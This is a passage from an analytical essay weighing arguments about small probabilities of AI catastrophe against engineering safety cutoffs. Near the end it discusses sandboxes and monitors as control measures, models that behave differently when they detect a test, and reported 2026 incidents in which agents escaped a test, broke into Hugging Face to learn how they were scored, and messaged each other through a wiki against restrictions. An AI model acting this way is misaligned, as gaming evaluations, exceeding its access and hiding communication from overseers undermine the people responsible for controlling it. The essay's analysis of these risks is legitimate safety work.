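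A more serious difficulty is that governments cannot avoid relying on some estimate. Suppose a pause in AI development would cost $1 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk, and a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million. If the risk is 1 per cent, the pause is worth

8 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ × 0.001 = $8 trillion

and if the risk is one in 100,000, it is worth only $8 billion. A government that rejects the pause is acting as though the risk is below about one in 800, even if it refuses to name a number. Narayanan and Kapoor's own view that restricting AI would probably increase the danger is also a forecast about an unprecedented technology, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject.

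Engineers usually treat an unreliable estimate as a reason to keep an event in the analysis, as the NRC's 2026 draft guide does. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because they think a government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Both rules make sense in their own settings. A company training the most powerful models seems closer to a reactor owner, since it may be exposing people to a danger they never agreed to. A student who modifies a small model at home has a much better claim to be left alone.

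### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that a person should try to believe in God even if God probably does not exist. A believer loses only some worldly pleasures if God does not exist, but gains eternal happiness if God does. Any chance above zero of an infinite reward outweighs every finite loss.

In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow sees the same reasoning in the case for AI safety. He had appeared on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio said repeatedly that if superhuman AI was even possible, it would be wildly irresponsible not to guard against it. Doctorow does not think today's methods will produce intelligence at all. He would rather people worried about bosses replacing workers with AI that cannot do their jobs, and about a financial crash when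 investors stop funding AI companies.

Pascal's mugging, a term coined by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a version of Pascal's wager without infinities. In a 2009 telling by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him a quintillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life in return. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10¹⁶ that this is true, the expected gain is still 100 happy days, which is worth far more than a wallet. If he becomes more doubtful, the mugger can promise more. Hardly anyone thinks Pascal should hand over his wallet, so something must be wrong with multiplying tiny probabilities by huge rewards without limit.

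Some arguments about AI resemble the mugger's. A person might say that 10⁴⁰ future lives depend on AI, and that even a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving them outweighs everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of reasoning, in which the value of the far future is so large that the probability hardly matters.

But most people who want action on AI do not think the probability is tiny. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent implies an expected loss of 30 million lives among people alive today. Bengio's argument would be Pascalian if he thought superhuman AI was barely possible, but Doctorow himself says Bengio is very certain that it is coming. They therefore disagree about the probability, and calling the argument a wager does not settle that disagreement.

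A more useful objection to Pascal's wager is the traditional one that some other god might punish people who believe in Pascal's, so the tiny chances on each side may cancel out. Precautions against AI could also backfire, for instance if a safety project sped up the development of dangerous systems. This is a reason to examine each precaution closely, but the good and bad effects are unlikely to cancel exactly for every precaution.

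### The de minimis principle

Pascal could protect himself from the mugger by ignoring any probability below some threshold. Philosophers call this the de minimis principle, and it is a frequency cutoff applied to decisions in general. The idea goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli, who in 1713 described what became the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds £1 to the expected winnings:

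½ × £2 + ¼ × £4 + ⅛ × £8 + … = £1 + £1 + £1 + …

The total is infinite, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. Bernoulli suggested that people ignore the very unlikely long runs.

In 1777 the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring chances below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. With that cutoff, only the first 13 terms count, and the game is worth £13. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton defends a much lower threshold of around one in two quadrillion, which makes the game worth £50. He thinks the right threshold can vary from person to person. He argues that people have only one life, so it can be reasonable not to spend it chasing rewards they will almost certainly never get.

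The principle is attractive because it stops the mugger and matches how sensible people behave when they cross a road or board an aircraft. But on the forecasts above, neither threshold would exclude AI. The superforecasters' figure is 38 times Buffon's cutoff and trillions of times Monton's. Whether a risk falls below Buffon's cutoff also depends heavily on the period over which it is measured. A man who runs a one in 10,000 risk of dying every day has a 3.6 per cent chance of dying within the year, which he would be unwise to ignore.

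In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson argue that a rule of ignoring very small chances can permit people to ignore even a certain death. For example, a slow poison might be sure to kill a man at some moment in the next 24 hours, with every moment equally likely. The chance that he dies in any given microsecond is about one in 100 billion. A poisoner who ignores chances below one in a billion could dismiss every one of these outcomes, although the man will certainly die.

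This is the splitting problem that let a hydrologist remove a flood from a plant's analysis by finding more causes for it. One remedy is to add up every outcome in which the man dies before applying the threshold. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that people seldom have the information to do this, because they would need to know all the ways a choice could cause a given harm, which is the work the principle was supposed to save them.

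The problem is acute for AI because a catastrophe could take many forms. People worry about engineered diseases, attacks on power grids, wars started by automated weapons and systems that escape control. If an analyst divides a total risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, about the superforecasters' median, among 100 equally likely scenarios, each one falls below a cutoff of 10⁻⁶ and the entire risk is screened out. A critic who asks for a detailed story and then dismisses each one as far-fetched may be dividing the risk in the same way unintentionally, because every added detail makes a story less probable. Grouping scenarios too broadly can also mislead. A category like "something terrible involving computers" is almost certain to exceed any threshold but is too vague to guide action.

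Petra Kosonen, in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps*, finds a different fault in ignoring small probabilities. People who do so can be led to accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. In a simplified example, an investor ignores chances below one in a million and owns a ticket that will be valid only if a coin lands heads. A valid ticket has a 1.5 in a million chance of winning £10 billion. Before the toss, the chance of winning is 0.75 in a million, so the investor treats the ticket as worthless and sells it for a penny. If the coin lands heads, the chance rises to 1.5 in a million, and the investor is willing to pay up to £15,000 to buy the ticket back.

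A regulator could make the same mistake with a technology that develops in stages, by ignoring a danger while a key breakthrough is still uncertain and then paying far more for protection after the breakthrough happens. In separate work, Kosonen argues that ignoring tiny probabilities would not by itself undermine the case for giving priority to the far future. Doing so may be a sensible defence against Pascal's mugging, but it does little to justify dismissing AI risk.

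### The claim that no one action changes the risk

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in April 2026 that both sides in the Pascal debate often look at the wrong probability. In his example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land on heaven in return for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly cannot affect the coin. The relevant probability is the chance that handing over the wallet changes how the coin lands. So a high estimate of AI risk does not by itself give anyone a reason to work on it.

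Thornley thinks that AI safety work can pass this test. The outcome is still open, he says, and most of his readers are at most about four steps of acquaintance away from a president or the head of an AI company. This part of his case is not very convincing, because influence fades along the way. If each person in the chain has a one in 100 chance of persuading the next, the chance of reaching the far end through four steps is

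0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸

A stronger reason is that small contributions add up. Suppose 20,000 people working on AI safety would together reduce the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Each person's average share is 5 × 10⁻⁷, so someone who ignored anything below one in a million would not do the work. If all 20,000 reasoned this way, they would fail to save 80 million lives in expectation. Most safety engineering works like this. A jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours, so a single training session on engine failure will probably never save anyone, but airlines would be wrong to cancel all such sessions.

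The average benefit per person can overstate what the next person to join would add, because others may already have done the most useful work. A contribution may also do harm, and people in AI safety disagree about which of their colleagues' projects do. If each person's work has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by as much, the expected benefit falls by four fifths, to 10⁻⁷. That is still equivalent to saving 800 lives in expectation, but a slightly more pessimistic estimate of the chance of helping would turn the benefit into a loss.

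The result of Thornley's test also depends on who is acting. A voter or a junior researcher may have almost no effect on the risk, while a government that can license AI companies or a company that can delay its own model could change it substantially. So a person can reasonably decide against a career in AI safety and still think the state should act.

### What an engineering cutoff relies on

LeCun also told his audience in Seoul that developing AI would be safer than building jets, provided it had proper safety standards. Airliners themselves are safe largely because designers and regulators work through a demanding process, and aviation's one-in-a-billion figure makes sense only within that process. Nuclear safety cutoffs depend on similar conditions, most of which advanced AI does not yet meet.

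| Condition | Nuclear plants and airliners | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded system | A fixed design with known materials and a limited set of tasks | General-purpose models that users connect to new tools and put to new uses |
| Failure data | Millions of hours of operation for pumps, valves and engines | Many recorded incidents, but none on the scale of a catastrophe, and models soon replaced |
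| Independent barriers | Separate systems in separate places, with known ways for them to fail together | Safety training, monitoring and restricted access, with unknown ways for them to fail together |
| A regulator who checks | Approval before operation, inspections and the power to ground a fleet or close a plant | No general requirement to demonstrate a failure rate before release |

AI comes closest to meeting the condition on barriers. Researchers distinguish alignment, which changes the model so that it is less likely to do harm, from control, which limits what it can do if it tries. One control measure is to confine an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) to a sealed computing environment called a sandbox. In principle, a sandbox still works when training has failed. But if the agent is skilled at finding software faults, the training failure that makes the sandbox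 necessary may also make it less likely to hold. Using a second copy of the same model as a monitor has a similar weakness, because both copies may make the same mistake.

AI systems are also harder to test than mechanical parts because, unlike a valve, they may respond to signs that they are being tested. Good behaviour in many tests could then be weak evidence of how a system behaves elsewhere, just as a program can handle many similar inputs correctly and fail on the next one.

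Data from ordinary use does not fill the gap. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* points out that a trend line fitted to deaths from today's AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction. That result would describe current technology, but the worry is about systems that do not exist yet. An airliner's safety record is useful because the aircraft flying next year will be much the same as the one flying today.

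The practice of ignoring events with a probability below one in a million does not support ignoring AI, because a regulator would not let an engineer drop a hazard from a plant's analysis with as little evidence of its rarity as we have for an AI catastrophe. This does not show that AI is dangerous, since a new technology can be harmless long before anyone can prove it.

### The 2026 incidents as near misses

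In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained internet access during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to find out how the test was scored. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), a later essay from Narayanan and Kapoor's project, describes this and other cases, including agents that used an old wiki to exchange messages despite restrictions on doing so.

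LeCun told Forlini that he has "zero concerns" about these incidents. He said that the agents did exactly what people had asked, that the sandboxes were badly designed, and that such failures are "totally preventable". The essay partly agrees, and finds that known control methods would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. It adds that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem, and calls for research, usable tools and company rules that ensure staff use them.

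It is only mildly reassuring that a failure was preventable. The corrosion at Davis-Besse was preventable too, but the NRC still counted it as a serious near miss because a barrier people had relied on was almost gone. The AI incidents similarly show that agents can get past restrictions when companies neglect basic precautions, and that at least one leading company did neglect them. The essay concedes that its authors had been too confident that companies would take such precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tasks such as hacking.

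The incidents are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Precursor analysis depends on a model of how the remaining safeguards could fail, and nobody has one for AI. If there were ten incidents a year like the one at Hugging Face, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of growing into a catastrophe, the expected frequency of catastrophe would be 10⁻³ per year. If the chance were one in 100 million, it would be 10⁻⁷. These figures are invented, and the incidents don't show which is closer to the truth.

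The essay treats the incidents as evidence that dangerous behaviour will appear gradually, because people caught these agents while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. This inference is reasonable for the agents that people caught, but it is weaker as a general rule, because an agent that hid its actions well would not be on the list. Public anger over fairly small harms is a better reason for hope, if it leads companies to change their practices before the harms get larger.

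### Proposals for a numerical limit

Some researchers want to give AI an explicit acceptance target. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that developers should have to show that their systems are safe before release, as the owners of nuclear plants do. He has suggested limiting the risk of extinction to about one in 100 million per year. The superforecasters' median implies a yearly risk about 5,000 times higher.

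The cutoff is not especially strict for a disaster of this size. With eight billion people alive, it would allow an expected 80 deaths a year, 80,000 times the US Bureau of Reclamation's guideline for a dam.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has asked AI companies to calculate what he calls the Compton constant, the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligent system. It is named after Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project. In 1942, some of his colleagues worried that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. In a 1959 article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance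 of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

There are good reasons to doubt the story. Buck's account appeared 17 years after the discussions, and some later versions turn "three in a million" into "one in three million", which is nine times lower. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, maintained that the physicists had found ignition to be impossible and had not calculated a probability. The known technical report, written by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller and dated 1946, compares the energy burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, by a factor of at least about 1.6. Turning that safety margin into a probability would require an estimate of how likely the calculation was to be wrong by that much.

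In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the expected energy, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. An error of that size in the wrong direction would have used up the whole safety margin in the calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

A Compton constant for AI would be even harder to calculate, because there is no equation for losing control. Tegmark and three colleagues made a start in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which tested weaker AI overseers against stronger AI opponents in four games. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, on which a 400-point gap would give the weaker side about a one in 11 chance in an ordinary game. With a gap of that size, they estimated that the overseer would succeed about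 52 per cent of the time in a debate, but only 9 to 14 per cent of the time in the other three games. Tegmark has spoken of a 90 per cent chance of losing control on the basis of such work. The experiments are useful for comparing methods of oversight, but the result depends heavily on the choice of game, and losing a game is very different from losing control of the world.

A developer also could not demonstrate from experience that its system met Russell's limit of 10⁻⁸ per year, because doing so at 95 per cent confidence would take 300 million years without a catastrophe. A company might instead produce a calculation that met the target on paper, as Boeing did for battery fires caused by overcharging, and then stop looking for other ways the system might fail.

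A regulator could guard against this by refusing to credit any claimed frequency lower than the evidence can support, as the ONR does for reactor vessels. For now, probably no company could show that a superintelligent system meets the limit. The limit would then in effect ban building one until researchers understood such systems much better. Critics who expect great benefits from AI would consider that a serious drawback, and could fairly ask for evidence that the danger is large enough to justify it.
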